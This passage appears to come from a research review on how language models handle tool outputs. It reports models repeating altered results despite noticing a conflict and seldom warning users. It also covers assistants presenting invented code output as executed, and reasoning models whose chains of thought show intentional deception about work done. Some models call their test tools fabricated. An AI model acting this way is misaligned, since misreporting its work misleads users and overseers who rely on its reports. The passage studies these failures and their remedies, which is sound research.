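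Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in the runs where they had answered with the altered number, and found that it often mentioned a conflict. The smaller model's reasoning did so in 87.9% of these runs and stated the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. Even when the reasoning stated the correct value, the final answer followed the tool. Across the interpreter and a similar test with web search, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated altered information included a warning to the user.

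Six models repeated the number 40.2% of the time when a tool call returned it, but only 1.8% of the time when the same output appeared in the user's message. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model could use a tool, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap. Still, models that check a figure from a user can evidently check one from an interpreter too.

Instructions to verify suspicious results with further tool calls reduced the figure from 40.2% to 30.4%, without lowering accuracy when the tool worked. A compulsory check worked much better in *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), which altered one tool result per problem on a set of 31 problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 100% to 81.5%. Both returned to 100% when the software made them review their solutions before submitting them. An optional check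 left them at around 80%, largely because they often didn't use it.

The two studies probably differ because they introduced different kinds of fault. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi altered a single call, so a model that repeated the calculation got the true value. This happened in 11 of the 55 runs with a compulsory review. Yang and colleagues altered everything the interpreter printed, so running the code again could not show the true value. The 31 problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without running code. A review would be less useful for a search through thousands of cases, where the model has no answer of its own to compare with the output.

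An interpreter is seldom faulty. The model is more likely to send it the wrong input, so that the output answers a different question. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested the effect of wrong input with simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. Gurram changed one detail of an agent's first tool call before it ran, for example from London to Manchester. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 matched pairs of runs. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points.

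Some newer models say in their reasoning that their tool results are fabricated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026) reports that during cybersecurity challenges, GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24% and the other models in fewer than 10%. A model that believes it is in a simulation may not behave as it would with real tools, so tests with altered outputs are harder to interpret for the models most likely to notice the alteration.

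### Claims to have run code

A model can also report a tool result when no tool has run, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues' student model did when it lost access to Python. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes real conversations in which an assistant presented invented output as the result of executing code. Users caught only some of these fabrications. In other conversations, assistants gave the result of a short piece of code without saying how they had got it, so users could not tell whether the code had run.

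Gurram measured how often 13 agents reported results without running any tool. The rates ranged from zero to 42.5%, and he traces them largely to the software around the models. The prompt asked for a tool call, but the software let the model keep writing after it. The model could then give a final answer based on an imagined result and end the session before the call ran. ToRA's loop avoids this by stopping the model at the end of each block of code.

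People don't reliably notice invented results. Three annotators judged a sample of these agents' answers against a short description of each task. In eight cases, the majority accepted a plausible answer from an agent that had not run a tool. The descriptions didn't contain the true values, so the annotators could judge only whether an answer was plausible.

Some false claims have causes other than faulty software. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that reasoning models sometimes claim to have done work that is beyond their abilities, and that their chains of thought often reveal intentional deception. The chain of thought is useful evidence of intent because a false claim alone could equally come from a model that has confused predicting an output with computing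 it.

A record of tool calls settles most of these cases, whatever the cause. It shows whether the code ran and what it returned, and the user can rerun the code. Gurram reran every successful call whose result depended only on its inputs and reproduced all 10,396 recorded results, apart from the dates in some forecasts. Software can then compare the final answer with the recorded output. It can also copy the last program's output into the answer, which restores the guarantee for that program but prevents the model from rejecting a wrong result.
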